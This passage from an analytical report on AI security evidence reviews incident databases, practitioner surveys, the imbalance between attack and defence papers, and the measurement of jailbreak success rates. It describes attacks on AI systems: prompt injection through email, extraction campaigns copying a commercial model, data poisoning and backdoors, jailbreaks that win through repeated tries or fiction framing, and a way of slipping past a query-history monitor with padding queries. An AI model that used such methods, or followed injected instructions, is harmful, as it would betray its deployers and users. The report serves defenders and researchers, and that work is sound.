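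In one of these entries AI did a poor review, in another a criminal used it, and in the third it worked as a defence. None involves an attack on a machine learning system, so a chart of "AI incidents in cryptocurrency" that included all three would give deployers no information about how often attackers target such systems.

Totals differ widely even among databases that concentrate on attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis of 500 adversarial attacks from a dataset linked to ATLAS, and another of 89 real-world scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. MITRE had only 57 case studies at the latest count, so the 500 must include many entries of some other kind. In the first analysis, 53.6% of the attacks targeted the model and 11.2% the deployment. These percentages describe what people entered in a dataset, so they are a poor basis for dividing a company's security budget.

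Incident databases are still useful for finding examples. A team about to give an agent access to its mailbox can look up similar systems and read what went wrong. It should then read the original report, because summaries may leave out the logs and permissions that matter most to a defender.

### Attacks that nobody sees or reports

Records are most complete for attacks that leave obvious traces. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in ordinary intrusions, using 1,214 records of techniques from 44 groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that targeted healthcare. No reconnaissance technique reached their two highest priority levels. They warn against concluding that reconnaissance is unimportant, because attackers' earliest moves leave the fewest traces and lead to the fewest published reports.

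Attacks can also take a long time to appear in the record. Five campaigns in Rahi and colleagues' data lasted an average of 517 days. They treat this as a minimum because a campaign enters the catalogue only after someone has publicly attributed it. An AI system introduced last year could already be under attack without the attack appearing in any record.

The same bias affects attacks on machine learning systems, perhaps more strongly. A successful evasion looks like a normal decision by the classifier. Membership inference consists of ordinary queries, and the attacker does the rest on their own computer. ATLAS rates membership inference only as "feasible", which could mean that criminals don't bother with it or that nobody has a log that would show it, and we can't tell which from the record. Extracting a commercial model, by contrast, takes so many queries that the provider has a good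 chance of noticing, which may be one reason the published figures are so large.

Victims and vendors also choose what to publish. Binance could hardly hide the loss of $6.3 billion, but a company that loses a few customer records to a prompt injection in an email may never find out, or may resolve the incident without disclosing it. Security companies gain customers by publicizing flaws. Model providers describe campaigns they caught, but seldom those they caught late.

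First accounts of an incident can change quickly. On 30 October, *The Binance breach came through a laptop, not a smart contract* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported Binance's explanation that attackers had compromised one engineer's laptop. Four days later, the explanation included three engineers, a fake employer and an AI tool. An analyst who mapped the incident on the first day would have recorded no AI technique. The later explanation is also preliminary, and an independent review is still to come.

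Very few reports give enough information to calculate a success or detection rate. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Those attacks and the one known success don't yield a meaningful success rate (it would be about 1.7%), because the count treats a blocked email and a five-month campaign as one attack each and omits attacks that nobody noticed. The OECD's entry on Binance's fraud systems reports 22.9 million blocked scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026, but not how many got through, so the detection rate can't be calculated.

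To help estimate risk, a report would need to give the period it covers, the number of requests or users in that period, the number of confirmed attacks, how the company found them and how many succeeded. Anthropic's report on extraction gives some of these figures, but not the total number of accounts or the number Anthropic wrongly suspected. A provider could publish both without revealing how its detectors work.

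Until providers do so, a deployer's best source for a rate is its own log. Suppose a company reviews a random sample of 3,000 of the emails its support agent has read and finds no injection. It can be about 95% confident that fewer than one email in 1,000 contains an injection its reviewers would recognize. If the agent reads 400 emails a day, there could still be almost three such injections a week. The result applies only to this mailbox and this period, but the company can't get a comparable figure from any public database.

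## What practitioners say they face and do

Researchers and government statisticians have surveyed people who build, buy or secure machine learning systems about what precautions they take, what outsiders can reach and why so few models have any protection. These surveys include companies that never appear in incident records, but respondents can only report what they know, and a company that keeps no log can't estimate attacks from its own records.

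### The picture in 2020

Later studies often start from *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), for which a team at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Most of the organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, banking and government, where one would expect more caution than usual.

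Only three of the 28 organisations said they secured their machine learning systems. Another 22 said they did not and lacked the tools, and three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the number without tools as 25 of 28, which is right only if the three government organisations also lacked them, so 22 of 25 is the safer figure. Most of the security engineers could not detect or respond to an attack on a model. Five organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" and worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware.

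Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and only two chose altered inputs, the attack researchers had studied most. The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. The team suspected that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which attacks people had heard about than of which they had experienced.

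Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already protected against attacks. Some organisations that rented models as a service expected the provider to handle that protection. Relying on the provider is still risky, because only the deployer can set an agent's permissions.

### What outsiders can reach

In the largest academic survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could do with their systems, rather than how secure they were. They then compared the answers with the access that six well-studied attacks require. Respondents filled in an anonymous questionnaire between April and July 2023. About half had models in production, and a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees.

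| Attack | What the outsider must be able to reach | Respondents whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
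| Property inference (learning general facts about the training data) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

The percentages are shares of all 271 people, including those who skipped a question, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. They show that the access required for each of the six attacks exists somewhere in practice, but not that the attacks would succeed there. Being able to read training data also does not always mean being able to change them.

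The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, let outsiders send inputs and see the results but access nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. Most respondents (75.5%) gave outsiders no access to the model itself, which supports the view that white-box attacks are mainly worst-case tests, at least for companies that train their own models.

The low figure for poisoning leaves out indirect routes. About 17% of respondents whose training data outsiders could not access still took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant malicious data before the company collected it. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, which could already contain a backdoor.

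Grosse and colleagues also concluded that research often assumes attackers have more power than is realistic. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they considered, the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of respondents took that much of their training data from public sources, while 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% used less than 10%. Even a small share of public data can still put language models at risk, since 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in the experiments described earlier.

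The number of queries an attacker can make shows a similar mismatch:

| Queries allowed | Respondents | Black-box evasion papers | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | | |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries, whereas most attacks in the papers needed a number in between. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit, so about 24% of respondents' systems would allow it. Reducing the attack to 100 queries would raise that share only to about 29%. The mismatch therefore matters less than it appears to in the table, and the 15.6% with no limit could protect themselves from many of these attacks by setting one. However,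 an attacker with many accounts can get around a limit on each, as the campaigns to copy Claude showed.

Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between how much respondents knew about AI security and how open their systems were. They suggest that openness may depend on the business model or the application. For example, a marketplace has to accept photographs from strangers even if its engineers know a lot about evasion attacks.

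The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and it did not cover prompt injection. Its figures therefore describe companies that work on their own models and data. They provide little information about a company that gives a third-party model access to its mailbox, where anyone can supply an input by sending an email.

### Why machine learning staff leave models undefended

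Interviews are better than questionnaires for finding out why practitioners do nothing about adversarial attacks. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement, so that people interested in it would not be more likely to apply.

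Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 freelancers, nearly half of whom had never heard of adversarial attacks on machine learning. Only one had tested a model against them, only one had a defence in place, and none monitored a model for attacks. The study was not designed to measure how common any of this is, and 21 interviews could not establish it. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

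Many practitioners had never had to learn about the subject. Their employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing, and their clients rarely asked about attacks on models. Those who looked for information found research papers hard to follow and podcasts too shallow to act on. A larger study by Boenisch and colleagues found a similar lack of knowledge. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reports that almost two thirds of the practitioners in that study rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the attacks on the researchers' list.

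Others knew about the attacks but misjudged how much access an attacker would need. One engineer's company offered its models through a public interface, yet he believed that an attacker could alter inputs only after breaking into the company's servers. A manager at a bank relied on the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models. Keeping intruders out would not stop a customer from attacking a model through queries they are allowed to make.

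Some participants had monitoring that might catch an attack by accident. One team compared its current data with the previous month's, and another waited for clients to report errors. These checks might reveal a crude poisoning attack, but they would not detect a single photograph that got past a filter.

Even people who wanted to defend their models ran into obstacles at work. Data engineers often did not know how colleagues would use the data, and data scientists did not know how the data had been collected or checked, so neither group could follow a poisoning attack from start to finish. Usually nobody was responsible for securing the model. Different participants said the job belonged to web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Deadlines were short, and one participant who worked in defence estimated that a team of specialists would cost millions of dollars a year.

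Some practitioners refused to accept lower accuracy in exchange for a defence, especially where mistakes cost money. This may be reasonable, because a company that is rarely attacked can make more mistakes with the defence than without it, as the figures for adversarial training showed. But a company with no monitoring cannot tell how often it is attacked.

Many participants said they would look for a ready-made software package, but none knew of one. Kumar and colleagues had already listed three packages for testing models against attacks in 2020, so publishing a tool is evidently not enough to make practitioners aware of it. Several participants said they would look first in the libraries and cloud platforms they already used, so a defence built into one of those would be more likely to reach them.

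*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but adds only a little. It surveyed 12 professionals and separately had 15 students try two training exercises, one of which involved poisoning a bakery's chatbot. Five of the professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Those with a background in security seemed more concerned about attacks than those with a background in machine learning, but with 12 people and six statistical tests, this difference could easily be due to chance.

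Of the 15 students, nine had previously learned about attacks on websites from hacking exercises, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. After the new exercises, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. The students were volunteers who already liked security, and they answered different questions from the professionals, so the study can't show how industry and academia differ. It does suggest that letting engineers try poisoning a toy system is a simple way to teach them about it.

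### How many organisations have prepared

None of the recent surveys gives a figure for how many organisations log what goes into their models. The survey with the best sample is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which chose businesses at random and weighted their answers to represent the whole country. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it in late 2025. Of these, 24% (about 7% of all UK businesses) had a security practice or process for managing AI's risks. Another 38% planned to introduce one within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

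Even the 24% is a generous measure of preparation for an attack, because a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot would count. DSIT does not say how many businesses test their AI systems or have an incident plan for them, but its general figures suggest that few small businesses do. Across all businesses, 25% had a formal plan for any kind of cyber incident, and 13% had hired or assigned people to try to break into their systems in the past year. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, 76% had an incident plan, which they could extend to cover AI.

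The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* for 2026 reports a much higher figure. It found that 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% did so periodically and 24% did so once. Much of the gap is explained by who responded. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the respondents as 804 executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders from 92 countries, while most British businesses have fewer than ten employees. The questions also differed, and the British figure includes companies that had not yet started using AI. A large company can compare itself with the 64%, but its smaller suppliers may be less careful.

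The closest figures on incident response come from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. It polled more than 3,400 people worldwide, including 681 in Europe (ISACA, 2026). Among the European respondents, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, while 21% said it could do so within half an hour. *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* (Compare the Cloud) adds that 42% were confident they could investigate and explain a serious AI failure.

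The answers don't support ISACA's suggestion that most organisations would leave a compromised system running for more than half an hour. An auditor who answered "don't know" may be unaware of an off switch that the operations team uses every week. Of those who gave an answer other than "don't know", about half said half an hour or less. The 59% who didn't know are still worrying, because the person who first notices an attack may not know whom to call.

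Answers can also depend on the respondent's rank. The training company SANS surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners and 57 security leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that half of the leaders, but only 36% of practitioners, said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme. Chance could account for much of the difference because the sample included so few leaders, but a programme that staff don't know about is unlikely to help them during an attack.

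### What respondents cannot know

Practitioners can describe their own budget or access rules fairly well, but they are much less reliable on whether anyone has attacked them. Grosse and colleagues asked how detectable attacks are on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, as they would if everyone had picked a number at random. The team discarded the question.

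Better monitoring can make a company look worse. In the British survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack of any kind in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest. DSIT notes that smaller organisations may be missing attacks because their monitoring is less sophisticated. If a company starts logging its models' inputs this year and reports its first prompt injection next year, the attacks may have begun earlier.

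Respondents also differ in what they count as an attack on AI. In earlier interviews cited by Kakkad and colleagues, Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners often confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats. The vulnerabilities that the 12 professionals described included general attacks on the overall system. The Binance theft would be hard to classify in any survey, because the thieves hijacked an AI tool during an otherwise ordinary intrusion. After an intrusion like that, two employees could honestly give opposite answers about whether their company's AI had been attacked.

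Grosse and colleagues recruited participants partly through an online community for machine learning security, and most of the organisations in the 2020 interviews had special reasons to care about security. Participants in both studies probably knew more about the subject than people at the average company, so the lack of tools in 2020 may have been even more widespread than the interviews suggest.

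Age is a bigger problem for the academic studies than for the polls. The study of 12 professionals came out in 2026, but some of them were recruited at a conference in 2023. None of the academic studies measures how companies protect agents that read email and call tools. The rise from 37% to 64% in the World Economic Forum's figures shows how much can change in a year.

Some of the answers fit the field records well. The analyst who worried more about phishing than about attacks on models was being reasonable, since 38% of British businesses reported phishing in the latest survey. The phishers who blurred or cropped logos needed only the kind of access that many respondents give to everyone. The records conflict most clearly with the belief that an attacker has to break in first. EchoLeak needed only an email, and the accounts that copied Claude used the same service as paying customers.

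When a company questions its own staff, it can avoid some of these problems by asking them to demonstrate something. For example, it can ask an engineer to find everything the AI support agent read last Tuesday, then time how long someone takes to switch the agent off. This is more useful than asking "Are our models protected?", which invites a guess.

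## Why attack papers report success rates and little defence guidance

Some of the freelancers Mink and colleagues interviewed had looked for help in research papers and found them hard to follow. Part of the problem may be researchers' choice of topics. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counts attack and defence papers and argues that researchers have too little incentive to work on defence.

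### Counting attack and defence papers

Zhang began with 16 reviews, nearly all of them "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organize what researchers know about a subject. Zhang labelled each paper the reviews cited as attack or defence according to its main contribution, and removed duplicates and papers that fitted neither label. That left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

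Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.10 to 1 at security venues (189 to 90) and by 1.12 to 1 at AI venues (332 to 297). At four large AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers. Zhang also counted attacks and defences in 21 other surveys. For the 15 that have a ratio, the mean was 2.15 attack papers per defence paper.

The overall figure depends heavily on which reviews go into it. Zhang's table gives the counts for each review before the removal of duplicates, so it is easy to leave one out and add up the rest:

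| Reviews included | Attack citations | Defence citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

The review of black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and five defences. The review of certified robustness, the kind of guarantee that randomized smoothing gives, cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. Both imbalances are expected given the reviews' subjects. Sixteen reviews of other subjects might have given a ratio near 1 or above 2.

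The venue figures have the same weakness. Zhang found ratios of 4.64, 10 and 17 at the three main computer vision conferences and suggests that research on altered images shaped the field's habits. But the review of black-box attacks covers image classifiers, and its team searched those conferences for papers using words such as "attack" and "black-box", a search that could by itself explain much of the pattern.

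Averaging the ratios also overstates the lead of attacks, because attacks are the numerator. For example, if one survey cites twice as many attacks as defences and another cites half as many, their mean ratio is 1.25 even though the two balance out. In total, the 15 surveys cite 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68 to 1. Zhang's table also contains a survey with 14 attacks and 68 defences but gives no ratio for it. Including that survey lowers the mean to 2.03 and the pooled ratio to 1.45.

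Attack papers still outnumber defence papers in each of these calculations. They do so in 12 of the 16 reviews (Zhang's text says 11, but the table shows 12), and the median review cites about 1.8 attacks per defence. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) counted the papers on evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023 and found 21 on attacks and four on defences. Research probably does lean towards attacks, but nobody knows the ratio to within a factor of two.

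### Advice inside attack papers

A count of papers can't show whether the attack papers contain advice for defenders. Zhang labels each paper by its main contribution, so an attack paper with useful advice on mitigation still counts as an attack paper. A defence paper may describe a training method that is useless to a company that rents its model.

No published study appears to have measured how many papers on attacking machine learning systems give defenders usable advice. The closest, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, updated 2026), examined 54 papers on language model agents that break into computer systems. Of these, 37 gave defenders no advice, 13 gave generic advice such as ordinary hardening measures, and only four suggested something specific to this kind of attacker, for instance a trap that wastes an agent's time. The agents mostly attack ordinary computers,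 so the proportions may differ for papers on attacking models.

Other studies have looked at disclosure, the practice of telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that disclosure was not widespread. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four top security conferences of 2024. Disclosure was among the ethical topics those papers reported most, but few of them weighed the harms of the research against its benefits. The conference papers cover all of computer security, so the pattern may differ for research on attacks against machine learning models.

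### Why success rates are hard to compare

Attack papers do reliably report a success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two such rates can be compared only if both estimate the same thing and measure it accurately. The team, mostly from Microsoft, shows that well-known jailbreaking studies fail one condition or the other.

In one of those studies, a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a version of the Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older method. These figures don't show which method is better, because the new one had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the older one produced a single final answer. With a 1% chance of success on each independent try, an attack would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

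Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model. They sent each request 50 times with a high setting for randomness, and for 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power may come from repeated attempts.

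Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were not harmful either. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered. A high success rate on requests like these is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

The number of tries allowed can change which attack looks best. On the Vicuna model, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewording a request succeeded 64% of the time, while wrapping it in a science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time. They then allowed both methods five answers per request, which meant cutting the rewording method from five lines of search to one. With that limit, the story method succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording method 16%.

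The success rate depends just as much on the target model. In the same tests, an attack using persuasion techniques succeeded on 22% of requests to Llama 2, 36% to Qwen3 and 100% to Vicuna. All three are small models, and two date from 2023, so a company that uses a current commercial model learns almost nothing from these percentages.

Most studies let software judge the answers, and its mistakes affect the rate in a predictable way. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then on average

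reported rate = t·a + f·(1 − a)

Suppose an attack actually succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If its mistakes on the first model are mostly missed successes (it counts 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes), the reported rate is 46%. If its mistakes on the second are mostly failures counted as successes (it counts 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes), the reported rate is 60%. A buyer would conclude that the first model is safer, although the two are equally easy to attack.

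A paper can reduce this problem by reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack. Researchers measure these rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, but human labellers also disagree with each other. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the people who labelled one of its two datasets had an agreement score of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement.

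Success is easier to judge for attacks on image classifiers, because the label is either right or wrong. These attacks are still hard to compare, since researchers grant their attackers different knowledge. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, the review behind the 172 attack citations, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks by what the attacker knows and can see. One published attack, which had four stand-in models to practise on, needed an average of 1,242 queries, against 2,317 for an older attack that had none. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same four models, it needed 117.

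They also object to comparing attacks by the number of calculation steps, since a real attacker cares about time. Some attacks run twice as fast as others, and one whose success rate was below 20% at the usual stopping point reached nearly 80% when it ran for longer. A deployer who relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the lack of a formal definition of what an attacker knows.

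### A 5% chance, tried 50 times

Suppose a paper reports that an attack on an agent succeeds 5% of the time. If every try has that chance and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

But 5% is an average over many requests, and the result after 50 tries depends on how the successes are spread out:

| How the 5% comes about | Success within 50 tries |
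|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance on each try | 92% |
| Half the requests have a 10% chance, and the rest never work | 50% |
| One request in 20 always works, and the rest never do | 5% |

A single-try success rate can't distinguish these cases, and a rate of zero doesn't rule out success on later tries. When Nguyen and colleagues tried 50 plain requests on Llama 2, none succeeded on the first try. They then repeated each request 100 times at a common default setting, and a second language model judged that half of them succeeded at least once. A rough check by hand put the share at 42%.

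Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes on the reported success rate. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 92% of requests after 50 tries at each.

Each of the attacker's 50 tries also gives the defender a chance to detect the attack. Suppose a monitor recognizes only one try in ten, but blocks that try and suspends the account. If the attacker can't open another account, the chance of success falls from 92% to about 31%. If they can open one after every suspension, it is still 90%. So even a weak monitor can be worth having, provided the service checks new accounts properly. An attack paper that reports only the 5% success rate per try doesn't show this, because it leaves out what the defender would see.

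### Why researchers might prefer attacks

Zhang's best-supported explanation is that reviewers hold defences to a stricter standard. They expect a defence paper to argue that a system withstands every attack within its threat model, including attacks not yet devised, whereas an attack paper only has to show that one system fails.

Eykholt and colleagues describe two defence papers that a leading AI conference rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one paper asked for tests with adaptive attacks. The researchers had already run some and asked how to design a stronger one, but got no answer. A reviewer of the other paper suspected that the defence merely made attacks harder to design.

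They contrast these with an attack paper that a security conference accepted in 2023. In its scenario, a hospital employee wants to open a patient's record without alerting the software that looks for suspicious access. The attack assumes that the employee has full access to the software's model. Even in the version with limited knowledge of the access records, the employee knows 30% of a week's entries, or about 24,700. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would know of 140.

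These examples show that the double standard exists, but not how common it is, since the team picked them to make the point. Reviewers also have good reason to be suspicious of defences, because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve they attacked.

Another possible explanation is that researchers can get a new result by applying a known attack to each new model. One of the 16 reviews describes "a surge" of membership inference papers after the GPT models appeared, many of them with weak tests. This fits the explanation, but we would need a comparable count of defence papers to show that new models benefited attack research more.

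Zhang also suspects that conferences reward a surprising failure more than a gradual improvement. The evidence, a difference between security and AI venues, is weak because the counts include only papers that were published and then cited. If a conference receives three attack papers for every defence paper and accepts a quarter of each, it will publish them at a ratio of 3 to 1 even if reviewers have no preference. Submission figures would show whether they do.

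In some fields, papers give little defence guidance partly because defences cost more to develop than attacks. One of the reviews concerns attackers who copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip it runs on. Researchers can do this with off-the-shelf laboratory equipment, whereas protecting the chip may mean redesigning it. Cost explains less in research on agents, because a rule that stops an agent from emailing strangers takes little code, and a university can test it as easily as a company can.

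Finally, companies may have defences that they don't publish. Zhang quotes a review whose team was "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model extraction, but that could be because such defences were secret or because they didn't exist. Anthropic's account of the campaigns to copy Claude is better evidence of unpublished defences, because it mentions defences but gives outside researchers nothing to test or build on.

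### The case for leaving the balance alone

Zhang does not want fewer attack papers and answers several objections to shifting the incentives towards defence.

One reason is that researchers have to map the threats before anyone can defend against them. Nobody could have designed a sensible defence against indirect prompt injection before someone had shown that an assistant may follow instructions contained in a web page. Attack research can also reassure people. One of the 16 reviews re-examined attacks on federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, and found that some threats to the privacy of those data were weaker than earlier papers had suggested. On this view, we should expect many attack papers in a field whose systems change every few months.

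Zhang replies that researchers have studied evasion, membership inference and model extraction for years, so another attack of these kinds adds less than a good mitigation would. That is convincing, though much less so for attacks on agents, which researchers are still mapping. Zhang adds that the gap between attack and defence papers opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, when a maturing field should have been closing it. This claim is weaker. It relies on the same 16 reviews, which can't show what has happened since 2022 because recent papers have had little time to be cited.

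A related objection is that premature defences do harm. A company that trusts a bad detector may drop the approval rule that would have protected it, and Carlini and colleagues' count of more than thirty broken defences shows that peer review doesn't keep bad defences from being published. But the remedy for badly tested defences is better testing, which is itself defence research. Eykholt and colleagues mention AI-Guardian, a defence that had flaws when it was published and that its designers improved by working with the people who attacked it. The objection also applies mainly to defences meant to keep a model from being fooled, and less to measures such as a cap on withdrawals, which still works when someone invents a cleverer prompt.

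The most serious objection is that many defences exist but hardly anyone can use them. Carlini and colleagues could reproduce only about a fifth of the published defences they selected, and the freelancers in Mink's study knew of no ready-made package. If usability is the main obstacle, publishing more defences would improve Zhang's ratio without protecting anyone.

Zhang accepts much of this and widens the proposal to cover engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they have learned. The remaining disagreement is about secrecy. A fix kept inside one company may work well there, but nobody else can examine it or learn from it. For a deployer, the objection seems right on the main point. It suggests judging the field by how many defences an ordinary team can install and test, which a count of papers does not measure.

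### What an attack paper could report

Attack researchers already collect much of what a defender needs by running their attacks. Suya and colleagues mention that with 10,000 queries, the best attacks almost always succeed if the service returns its full list of scores, but only about 20% of the time if it returns just the label. They use these figures to compare research settings, but a company could also use them to estimate how much protection it would gain by hiding its scores.

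Researchers can also describe what an attack looks like in the logs. Eykholt and colleagues did this for a black-box attack on an image classifier. The attack needed 63 queries on average, most of them nearly identical to the one before. A detector that compared each query with the previous 50 caught it in 76 of 100 trials. Attackers could push their earlier queries out of the detector's memory by sending enough harmless pictures in between, and then they almost always got past it. A defender learns from this which pattern to look for, how much history to keep, and how the attacker will respond.

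The table lists what an attack paper could report, illustrated by an invented attack on the photo filter of the marketplace from the mapping section.

| Item | Example | Use to a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, with technique numbers | A seller with an ordinary account who sees only "accepted" or "rejected"; AML.T0043.002 and AML.T0015 in ATLAS 2026.07 | Check whether its own system gives outsiders that access |
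| Cost | 3,000 uploads, two days, $40 of rented computing | Judge who would bother |
| Success by number of tries | 2% after 100 uploads, 30% after 1,000, 80% after 3,000 | See what an upload limit would achieve |
| Traces in logs | Varied photographs at a steady rate, day and night, from one account | Search old logs and write an alarm |
| Defences tried | An upload limit and a similarity check, each against an attack adapted to it | Choose between them |
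| False alarms | The share of honest sellers each defence flagged, including those with many photographs of one product | Estimate the staff needed |
| Disclosure | Who heard about the flaw, when, and what they changed | Ask the supplier whether the fix is in place |

The access an attack requires is probably the most valuable of these, because Grosse and colleagues found that research often assumes more powerful attackers than real systems allow. A paper should also compare its attack with a crude version, since blurred and cropped logos were enough for the phishers in Apruzzese's field study.

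Researchers who attack a downloaded model in a laboratory have no production logs, so they can't know how many legitimate customers a defence would inconvenience. They can still save the sequence of their queries and share it on request with defenders, who can replay it against their own monitors. Publishing an attack's cost and query count helps attackers plan a little, but it helps defenders more, because attackers can measure both themselves and a defender who has never run the attack has to guess.

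### Who asks for it

Some conferences now require part of this list. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. USENIX Security has the strictest rules, requiring authors to describe a mitigation or list the risks that remain without one. IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS encourage mitigations or ask for them in some circumstances. All four expect authors who find a vulnerability to coordinate its disclosure. The other two, IEEE EuroS&P and ACM AsiaCCS, ask for neither mitigations nor coordinated disclosure and cover ethics in a sentence or two. All six can reject a paper that handles ethics badly.

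None of the seven items in the comparison covers query counts, traces in logs, technique numbers or false alarms. The rules are also about ethics, so "mitigation" includes limiting harm the research itself might cause. An author could satisfy them by withholding the code, without giving deployers any new information.

Most of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito read came out before these rules, so repeating the study in a few years could show whether the rules work. There is plenty of room for improvement, since nine of the papers describe bypassing a language model's safeguards to run their agent, and none of the nine reports telling the model's provider how.

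Less evidence exists about what AI vendors ask for in a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares vendors' rules for reporting flaws with 320 recorded incidents involving 47 vendors and with the subjects of 359 research papers. The comparison addresses which kinds of flaw the rules cover, but not whether a report must include the attack's cost or a sample of its traffic.

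Disclosure to vendors also works less well for models than for ordinary software, where it usually leads to a patch and instructions for installing it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection, reports that its findings were disclosed to OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper calls it "a grey area" whether this was a new vulnerability, because everyone already knew that prompts steer language models. When every language model shares a weakness, there may be no patch, and the advice in the attack paper may be the only help a deployer gets.

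## What official guidance tells deployers to do, and what supports it

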